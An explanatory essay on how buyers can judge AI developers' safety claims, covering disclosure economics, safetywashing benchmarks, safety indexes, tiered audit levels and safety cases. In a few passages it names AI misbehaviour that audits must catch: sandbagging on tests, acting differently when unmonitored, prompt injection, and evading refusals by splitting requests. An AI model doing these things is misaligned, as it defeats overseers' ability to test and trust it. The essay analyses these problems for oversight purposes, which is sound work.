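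General customers waited about nine weeks for a comparable model. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The revenue figures in Anthropic's S-1 imply sales of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If an immediate release would have raised sales by 10% for those nine weeks, the restriction cost the company about $800 million.

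Pouladian (2026) argues in the newsletter article *The Compute Confession* that Anthropic limited access to its model mainly because it lacked the hardware to run it for everyone. If so, the restriction may have cost Anthropic little, because it could not have served more customers anyway.

The cost of delaying a release also depends on how rivals catch up. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes a pessimistic case in which developers never recover their costs, because cheaper open models, mainly from China, are soon trained on the outputs of whatever the developers release, a practice called distillation. If rivals catch up mainly through distillation, the profitable period starts at release and a delay only postpones it, but if they catch up through their own research, each week of delay shortens it.

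Anthropic also gained from the restriction. Pouladian lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the organisations that joined the Glasswing announcement, and any of them would be a valuable customer or ally. Anthropic could hardly explain the danger without advertising the model's capabilities, so some critics treated the warning as publicity. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* presents the decision as restraint, and notes that Anthropic issued a 244-page system card even though it did not plan a general release.

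Both interpretations fit what outsiders could see. A company that feared hackers would have limited access, and so would one that was short of chips and wanted attention. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns that different audiences may interpret the same public signal differently, and that people can misread a signal even when no one means to mislead them.

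The evidence about the model's danger is better than the evidence about Anthropic's motive for turning customers away. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public record in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic therefore had something to worry about, but it could still have turned customers away because it was short of chips. Figures on its spare computing capacity in April would be better evidence of its motive, because a shortage couldn't explain the decision if Anthropic had plenty.

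Even on the favourable interpretation, a hospital shouldn't infer too much from restricted access. Spence observed that a characteristic may be informative for one type of job and not for another. Similarly, Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos suggests that it is concerned about hackers misusing a model, but is weaker evidence of how thoroughly it tests for misbehaviour by the model itself. The same caution applies to OpenAI's decision to limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

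### What buyers can infer from silence

Developers can also show quality without making a sacrifice, by publishing test results that nobody can fake. Suppose each developer knows how its model scored on a reliable safety test, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If nobody published, hospitals would assume each model had the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Hospitals would then assume an average of 25 for the rest, and developers above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the developers with the lowest scores were silent.

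The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. It implies that a hospital should treat a missing result as bad news if the hospital knows that the developer has the result and could publish it freely.

Publishing often harms the developer, however. A safety report can help attackers, inform competitors or give lawyers material for a lawsuit. If the harm equals a loss of 10 points, developers that score below 20 stay silent. Hospitals assume that the silent ones score 10 on average, so a developer with 20 points gains just enough by publishing to offset the harm. If the harm equals a loss of 30 points, every developer below 60 stays silent, and hospitals can't tell a middling developer from a terrible one.

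Developers can also benefit from withholding results if buyers don't notice. Suppose publishing is free, but half the hospitals overlook missing results and go on assuming a score of 50. Developers that score below about 33 then do better by publishing nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people tended to withhold unfavourable information, and many of those who received no information were not suspicious enough. Noticing a missing result is harder for AI buyers than for these participants, because a hospital may never have heard of the test.

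Buyers can miss bad news even when a developer publishes it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic reported declines in some safety measures but gave them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. One decline was in blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts malicious instructions into a model's input. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considered the problem common to frontier developers.

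In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows, with an A for scores of at least 90, a B for scores in the 80s and a C for scores in the 70s. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene scores rose by about 5%. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. They also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

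Later research contradicted the estimate for illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used more data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. Illness would have fallen as the outbreak faded, even without grade cards. The same method showed a similar apparent benefit in other southern counties, none of which had changed their grading.

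The re-analysis does not undermine the evidence that customers responded to the grades. It is less certain that kitchens became much cleaner, because inspectors may have given an A to restaurants that fell just short of one. Published safety scores for AI models could likewise rise faster than the models' safety, particularly if developers choose the tests.

### Why harmless intent is hard to signal

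Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, sets a demanding standard in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Outsiders should be highly confident that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, enable someone else to cause one, or let anyone steal the means to do so. They should also be confident that the developer's statements about risks and how people use its technology are complete and accurate. Finally, the developer must not be planning deliberate harm, and outsiders must be able to detect any change in its plans early enough to act.

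AI makes this difficult because it is a general-purpose technology. A model that finds software flaws for a hospital to repair could also find them for an attacker. Outsiders therefore learn little about one use from proof that another is harmless. The evidence they need may also expose private data, trade secrets or security weaknesses. Brundage points out that even cars, which have a much narrower purpose, are hard to check, as Volkswagen's emissions scandal showed.

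He does not think the problem is hopeless. Nuclear rivals have agreed to inspect each other's weapons facilities, and inspectors visit chemical factories without revealing trade secrets. AI development needs large amounts of computing power, which outsiders can track. Governments could also require every developer to disclose the same information, so that none puts itself at a disadvantage by going first. That would weaken one reason decent developers stay silent.

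Brundage acknowledges that a fully convincing signal may require a developer to give up some freedom to change course, which may be unacceptable to some. He also proposes rewarding people who report false claims of harmlessness, such as when a laboratory shows outside auditors a carefully chosen model. A developer planning such a deception would then have to worry that any employee who knew of it might report it.

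## The view that safety reputations are mostly marketing

Brundage proposes rewarding people who report false safety claims, which assumes that developers have something to gain from making such claims. Sceptics agree, but doubt that developers gain as much from doing the safety work. They argue that customers won't pay to prevent disasters that mostly hurt other people, that many published safety scores measure general ability instead, and that talk of danger makes a product sound powerful.

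### Who would pay to prevent a disaster

A hospital that buys a more accurate model benefits directly, because its discharge letters contain fewer mistakes. If the same model helped an attacker shut down a power grid, the hospital would bear only a small part of the damage. Economists call harm to people who aren't part of a sale an externality.

A round of testing might cost $10 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average, that testing is worth $100 million to the world. But if the developer's customers would together bear only 1% of the damage, it is worth only $1 million to them, and they won't pay enough to cover its cost. This would be true even if they could see every test.

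In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, expect AI companies to underinvest in preventing harm to people other than their customers. They compare this harm to the risk from a brake fault that led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018, which could have hurt pedestrians as well as the cars' occupants.

They add that competition can make safety a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Take two developers racing for a prize worth $100 million. If they are equally careful or equally careless, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skimps on safety, it wins nine times out of ten. Each developer that skimps also creates a risk of accidents that costs both of them $10 million on average. A developer can then expect to earn:

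| | Rival is careful | Rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | $50 million | $0 |
| Developer skimps | $80 million | $30 million |

Each developer earns more by skimping, whatever its rival does, so both skimp and earn $30 million each. They would have earned $50 million each if both had been careful. The table doesn't include the damage to the public because neither developer pays for it.

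Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by launching early, don't race to the bottom in the same way. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. In the example, a $40 million penalty for skimping would make care the better choice in both columns. Courts can make developers pay for some of the harm they cause, though a catastrophe may cost more than any developer can pay.

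Developers may also cooperate without a penalty if cheating gains them little and they trust each other. Suppose a developer that skimped on safety while its rival was careful earned only $45 million. Being careful would then be the better choice for any developer at least 86% sure that its rival would be careful too. A developer in this position might sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to advance alignment. Sceptics can fairly reply that Anthropic gives up little by making such an appeal until its rivals accept it.

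Askell and colleagues assume that companies are in a race, but acknowledge that later entrants sometimes do better than the first because they can learn from its research and mistakes. They also treat companies as wanting only profit, though they find this implausible and warn that doing so can be self-fulfilling.

Amodei's point that some safety work also improves the product suggests a more direct reply, which is that customers pay for some disaster prevention without meaning to. A model that uses a hospital's computers for a task nobody requested wastes the hospital's money, and it is also an early warning that people may struggle to control the model. The same engineers can work on both problems with the same monitoring and training methods. If the $10 million round of testing also saved customers $12 million in everyday errors, they would pay for it, and everyone else would be protected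 at no cost.

This reply fails for safety work that brings customers no everyday benefit. A hospital gains nothing noticeable when a developer checks whether its model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Even a hospital that cared about everyone's safety would have as much reason to reward a developer for sharing its safety research with rivals as for using it, and purchasing departments seem unlikely to reward sharing.

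### Safety scores that rise with ability

Developers publish safety scores, but these may be weak evidence of how much care the developers took. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure anything other than general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

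The team began with 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores of 26 chat models on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination, which served as a single ability score, captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

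| What a good score means | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| People would like the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It answers hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| It avoids stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ | −37.3% |
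| It resists prompts people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| It doesn't simply agree with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with ability, and most of those also correlated with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore improve many of its safety scores just by training a bigger model. The benchmarks that didn't correlate closely with ability mostly concerned bias, deliberate attacks, sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

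Two measures of the same property can give opposite results. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the sum of two terms:

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

where *c* is the model's stated confidence, *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, and a lower total is better. The first term measures calibration. The second mostly rewards being right. A model that is 70% sure and right 70% of the time scores 0.21, while one that is 99% sure and right 99% of the time scores about 0.01, although both are perfectly honest about their uncertainty. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

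Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results from the unambiguous questions in BBQ as a safety measure. Those results correlate 76.8% with ability, and BBQ's creators included the questions as an ordinary comprehension test for comparison with the ambiguous ones.

None of this proves that developers intend to mislead, although the paper lists public relations among the causes of safetywashing. The scores are still useful, since a hospital is better off with a model that avoids misconceptions, whatever the reason. But it shouldn't treat the score as evidence of the developer's care, because a careless developer with enough computing power could get the same one. By Spence's reasoning, buyers learn more from a good score on a test where more capable models usually do worse, since the developer probably had to work to get it.

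The study's models, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far weaker than those of 2026, so today's correlations may differ. Later work also criticizes the conclusions people draw from tests. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* finds that people often use GPQA, a respected science benchmark, to support inflated claims about reasoning. The measures not accused of safetywashing have other problems. Gupta et al. (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of deception and sycophancy use vague concepts and fragile data, and need stronger evidence before anyone bases decisions about releases or regulation on them.

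### Warnings that advertise

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that fear helps to sell AI. Investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and need to believe that they are buying something extraordinary. If a technology could end civilisation, he reasons, it can surely deal with a customer's email. He accepts that the danger may be real and that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". One of his examples is Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". His resignation is good evidence that he meant it, but his warning could still make Anthropic's models sound more impressive.

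Developers can also make a story more frightening by leaving out details. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes how the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card omits the testers' prompts and interventions.

Some critics think this kind of talk also helps developers avoid outside scrutiny. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru accuses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

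Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, makes a similar charge against Anthropic. In February 2026 the company replaced its earlier safety commitments with a framework that CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) describes as nonbinding. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says that Anthropic had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and was now dropping it to show that it was "open for business". She thinks its policies had always focused on future catastrophes and given too little attention to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

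That seems to contradict the externality argument, according to which developers will fix everyday errors and neglect catastrophes. Both could be true if developers talk about catastrophes more than they spend on preventing them.

Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, also criticises a filter meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports that she considers the filter "security theater" because it is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Outsiders can't check whether she is right without seeing the training data. She contrasted unsubstantiated claims about extinction with the rigorous methods of established risk assessment in November 2026, according to AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*.

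The publicity argument has weaknesses too. Warnings may put customers off. Amodei has had to answer the charge that they damage AI's image. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he blames a wider "crisis of trust" and rejects advice to run a cheerful marketing campaign. Warnings also invite regulation. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, shares the critics' view that Anthropic's warnings serve its own interests. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports Anthropic's reply that it didn't support SB 53, a California AI safety law, until the law exempted all but the biggest developers. A company trying to burden smaller rivals would have wanted the law to cover them, although a large developer might still prefer a weak law to a strong one.

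Some warnings also turn out to be accurate. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport suggests that Mythos might be little more than an older model tuned for a few benchmarks, and he recommends discounting AI companies' own claims almost entirely for now. But Epoch AI's review, which did not rely on Anthropic's word alone, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. A hospital that ignored Anthropic's warning because it was good publicity would have underestimated the threat to its own computers.

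Anthropic's S-1 is harder for the sceptics to dismiss as marketing, because American law lets investors sue over misleading statements in it. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the document covers AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out its risks to everyone else. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills among people who rely on it. He wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to outsiders.

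The warnings don't oblige Anthropic to do anything about the risks, either. It can tell investors that its models may develop too fast for its safety measures and still keep training those models. The threat of a lawsuit at least gives it a reason to be accurate, and Anthropic notes in the filing that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

### What would count against the sceptics

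A hospital can roughly estimate how much a developer's public warning should affect its opinion of that developer. Suppose it thinks the developer is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic, and that 90% of sincere developers would issue public warnings, compared with 60% of opportunistic ones. A warning should then raise its confidence that the developer is sincere from 50% to 60%. Suppose the hospital instead learns that the developer spent $100 million on safety work that no customer would notice. If half of sincere developers would do that and only 5% of opportunistic ones, its confidence should rise from 50% to 91%.

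Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms meets only part of this standard. The refusal seems to have hurt the company, and *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as still dealing with a Pentagon blacklist in August. But customers almost certainly noticed the refusal. Axios (2026) treated Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines in government contracts as part of their contest for public approval, along with a Super Bowl advertisement in which Anthropic mocked OpenAI for putting ads in its chatbots. The dispute was also about how the government could use the models, so it provides little evidence of how thoroughly Anthropic tests them.

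Figures on safety spending would be more useful. International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released some in September, days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. A total would still need to be broken down, because it could include work that customers notice and pay for. The developer also chooses what to count and when to publish it. Developers that say little about danger, whether in America or China, don't become more trustworthy by avoiding the subject. For any developer, the best evidence against the sceptics would be budgets, test logs and records of postponed launches that were not written for customers.

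## The view that trust must rest on independent audits

Supporters of independent audits want outside experts to check a developer's claims and practices, with access to non-public records, and publish their conclusions. Companies already open their accounts to financial auditors on similar terms. A hospital buying an AI system could learn a lot about the developer from its budgets, test logs and records of postponed launches, but it will probably never see them. Some contain trade secrets, some would help attackers, and few hospitals employ anyone who could interpret them.

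Other outsiders rate developers without such access. Their ratings give an idea of how much a buyer can learn from public information alone.

### What outsiders can rate

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on how much they disclose. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the first edition, in 2023, covered 100 aspects of how companies build their models, how the models work and how people use them. The best of the ten companies scored 54 out of 100.

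Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that thirteen companies averaged 40 in the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, well below the previous year's average. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. Five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

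The index measures disclosure, so a developer could in principle score well by describing poor safety work in detail. Its results also become outdated quickly. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the latest edition assessed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have since replaced those models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to judge the safety work itself. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected public documents and companies' survey answers. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas against absolute standards, using 37 indicators as a guide. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4 equals an A. The table gives the July 2026 results overall and for three of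 the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | B− | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | B− | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | F | F |
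| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | D− | F | F |

Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity. No company did well in this area. The three leaders got their best grades for information sharing, the area that outsiders can judge most directly.

A hospital can reasonably conclude that Anthropic publishes more about its safety work than xAI does. It should be more careful with small differences, such as the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven experts disagreed. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

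The biggest limitation is that the experts had to rely on what companies chose to publish or tell them. They concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' conduct, which makes stated commitments a poor guide to what companies do.

### Why publishing more is not enough

Developers could improve their scores by publishing more, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems. Developers have good reason to withhold some of what matters most, such as details of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon. What they do publish often omits the exact conditions of a test, and readers can't tell whether a company softened or left out bad results. Even complete records would take an expert to interpret.

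The paper predicts that non-public information will become more important because developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use. Models may also learn to sandbag, or deliberately perform badly on tests whose results could lead to restrictions on them.

Developers' own experts can inspect everything, but they work for companies that want to release their systems. The paper compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns and regulators left too much of the checking to the manufacturer. It also cites some direct evidence that outside testing helps. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

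Audits might also make reputation work better. In the earlier example, where customers had a 2% chance of discovering skipped tests, a developer's reputation had to bring in $50 million a year to keep it careful. If an auditor raised that chance to 50%, $2 million a year would be enough. Careful developers would also find it easier to stand out from careless ones that make the same claims, which would reduce Akerlof's problem. This assumes that the auditor is competent and honest, and that customers act on its reports.

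Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more auditing. That is a reason to treat the paper's estimates of cost and feasibility with some caution, though its argument about confidential information doesn't depend on who makes it.

### How much an audit takes on trust

"Audited" can mean that someone spent three weeks testing a model or that inspectors can enter a data centre without warning. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much auditors take on the developer's word.

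Suppose a developer tells hospitals that before every launch it tests how the model behaves when its inputs suggest nobody is monitoring it, and that it does not release any model that fails.

At AAL-1, called limited assurance, the auditor examines one system, mostly from outside. It sends requests to several versions of the model, reads the model's written reasoning and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The developer also provides an organisation chart, some documents and interviews with key staff. The auditor could run its own tests of unmonitored behaviour and report that it found nothing alarming, but it would largely have to rely on the developer's account of how it trained the model and whether it ran the tests before earlier launches. A clean result is fair evidence against glaring faults but poor evidence against deception, because a developer that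 lied about its records could get the same result.

In an AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, the auditor would look for evidence that the developer did what it said. The auditor would get partial access to the internals of important systems, samples of training and test logs, records of past incidents, and the documents behind launch decisions. They would repeat some of the developer's tests and ask staff in several departments how they make decisions in practice. They would also compare statistical patterns in the models' outputs to confirm that customers are getting the model they examined.

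An AAL-2 auditor assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. Suppose the developer made 200 launch decisions in a year, counting small updates, and skipped the tests for 10 of them. If the auditor checks 20 decisions at random, it has about a 66% chance of finding at least one skipped test. If the developer skipped the tests only once, to release its most valuable model sooner, the chance is 10%. The auditor should therefore check the biggest launches as well as a random sample, though neither check will help if the developer has falsified the records.

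High assurance, or AAL-3, removes most of the developer's control over what the auditor sees. Auditors can examine any model, process or decision, including the weights, the training data and internal messages about safety. They stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. They also check how the company uses its computing power. If its chips did 100 units of work in a month and its records account for only 80, the auditors ask whether the other 20 went into training an undisclosed model. They still have to assume that their monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

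AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for a developer that might cheat at every opportunity. Several independent teams would make surprise inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. They would also use attestation, a cryptographic or hardware-backed statement that a particular model or program was the one that ran. The paper compares this to verifying an arms-control treaty and suggests that an agreement between the United States and China might need it. Even then, someone might cheat in a way that no inspector had thought of.

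| Level | Time | Rough cost | When the paper thought it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already in use |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain, and its last two dates assumed large investments soon after January 2026. In December 2025 the best audits had reached AAL-1, and most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Neither level would reliably catch a developer that set out to deceive its auditor.

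Large developers can afford these prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Qualified auditors are harder to find than the money to pay them, and developers worry about giving outsiders access to weights that a rival or a foreign government would like to steal. The paper suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on computers that let them run tests without copying anything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried the second approach, though only on small models not in commercial use.

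### Why the audit should cover the whole company

An auditor can be right about the model it examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The error is easy to make because a developer has many models, and the one on sale may be the best behaved. An audit of Anthropic's products alone, for example, would not have covered its unreleased "Model 2".

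A system can also be unsafe when its parts seem safe. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a single conversation but help someone who splits the request across two. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe to use. A developer might also protect its customer-facing service well but store its weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested.

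The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine a company's models, its computing hardware and its governance, meaning how it makes decisions and who is responsible for them. Auditors can better judge how far to believe a safety document if they know who wrote it and what that person stood to gain from it. The experts behind the AI Safety Index had a related concern, and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely.

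Even an audit of a whole company needs criteria to measure the company against. An auditor might confirm that a developer followed its own safety policy without showing that the policy was any good. The paper acknowledges that there are not yet agreed, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. It recommends that auditors use laws, industry standards and expert judgment as well as companies' own promises, but experts disagree about some of the most important questions, such as how to tell whether a model is aligned.

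The audit described in the paper would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft and tampering, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, but not gradual changes to society, including the loss of skills that Chakravorti found missing from Anthropic's filing. The paper also concentrates on models whose weights are private. A hospital that runs a published model from Meta or a Chinese laboratory on its own computers would need a different kind of check, because it controls many of the safeguards itself.

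### When a finding should lapse

An accurate audit of an AI service may become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer can alter the service without changing the product's name. The developer can change the model's instructions, loosen a filter, connect the model to new software or send some requests to a cheaper model.

Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. A hospital's certificate might cover a model that can read patient records and draft letters. If the developer then let the model send the letters itself, the certificate would become invalid or drop to a lower level until an auditor had reviewed the change.

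How often auditors check something should depend on how quickly it changes. They might assess a company's safety culture and management once or twice a year, and review a training run, a launch or a serious incident when it happens. Software would have to monitor the model's everyday behaviour for changes, because no human team could keep up with them.

It is hard to decide which changes to a system should cancel its certificate. If every small update did, hospitals would rarely have a valid one, but if only large updates did, a developer could make fifty small changes and end up with a very different system under the same certificate. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how big an error has to be before it matters, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent.

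### How a safety case makes a claim checkable

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks down claims that are too vague for an auditor to check, such as "Our model is safe for hospitals." Engineers already write safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share them, and consider using them to check whether companies comply with future rules.

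For example, suppose a developer claims that fewer than one discharge letter in 10,000 will reach a patient with a serious error introduced by the model. It supports this main claim with four narrower ones.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What an auditor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes a serious error in fewer than 1 letter in 1,000 | Doctors checked 3,000 trial letters and found no serious errors | Did the trial include the most complicated patients? |
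| Doctors miss fewer than 1 in 10 of these errors before signing | Doctors missed 20 of 400 errors that researchers planted | Are planted errors easier to spot than the model's own? |
| The model is equally careful when nobody seems to be checking | It did equally well in tests that appeared to be unmonitored | Could the model tell that these were tests? |
| The hospital is using the system that the developer tested | Both give statistically similar outputs and have the same settings | Has anything changed since the comparison? |

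The first figure is based on the chance that the trial would find no serious errors. If the model made a serious error in 1 letter in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 letters. If doctors then missed 1 error in 10, one letter in 10,000 would reach a patient with a serious error. Doctors missed 1 in 20 of the planted errors, so assuming 1 in 10 leaves some margin.

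The hospital can now dispute a specific part of the case. Its doctors might say that planted errors are usually obvious, such as a dose ten times too high, whereas the model tends to leave out a drug the patient should keep taking. If doctors miss half of those omissions, as many as one letter in 2,000 could reach a patient with a serious error, and the case fails. The developer would have to improve the model, add another check or make a weaker claim.

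The third row is the hardest to support. Doctors can count mistakes in letters, but nobody has an equally good way to show that a model behaves the same when it believes it is unobserved. A safety case can't supply the missing evidence, but it makes the gap easier to see if someone other than its author reads it critically. Under the AAL scheme, auditors verify most or all of a safety case at AAL-2, and every part that matters at AAL-3.

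In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

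According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. This goes beyond testing a finished product, because it applies to models that customers may never see. But this is the company's own account. A hospital would have more reason to rely on these procedures if an outside auditor had read some of the safety cases and confirmed that a weak one could stop a launch.

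### The White House accord

The American government has started to push for outside auditors without requiring them by law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that in September the vice president presented the industry accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

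The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
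| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

With these deadlines, it is easier to tell whether a company has hired an auditor than whether the auditor has done anything useful. Stan notes that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list also doesn't specify what they must be allowed to see, whether they must examine unreleased models or whether the public will learn what they find. A company that hired a firm for a three-week AAL-1 review of one product could meet the deadline as fully as one that opened all its records. Each company also chooses its own auditor, and how auditors are paid affects how freely they can criticise.

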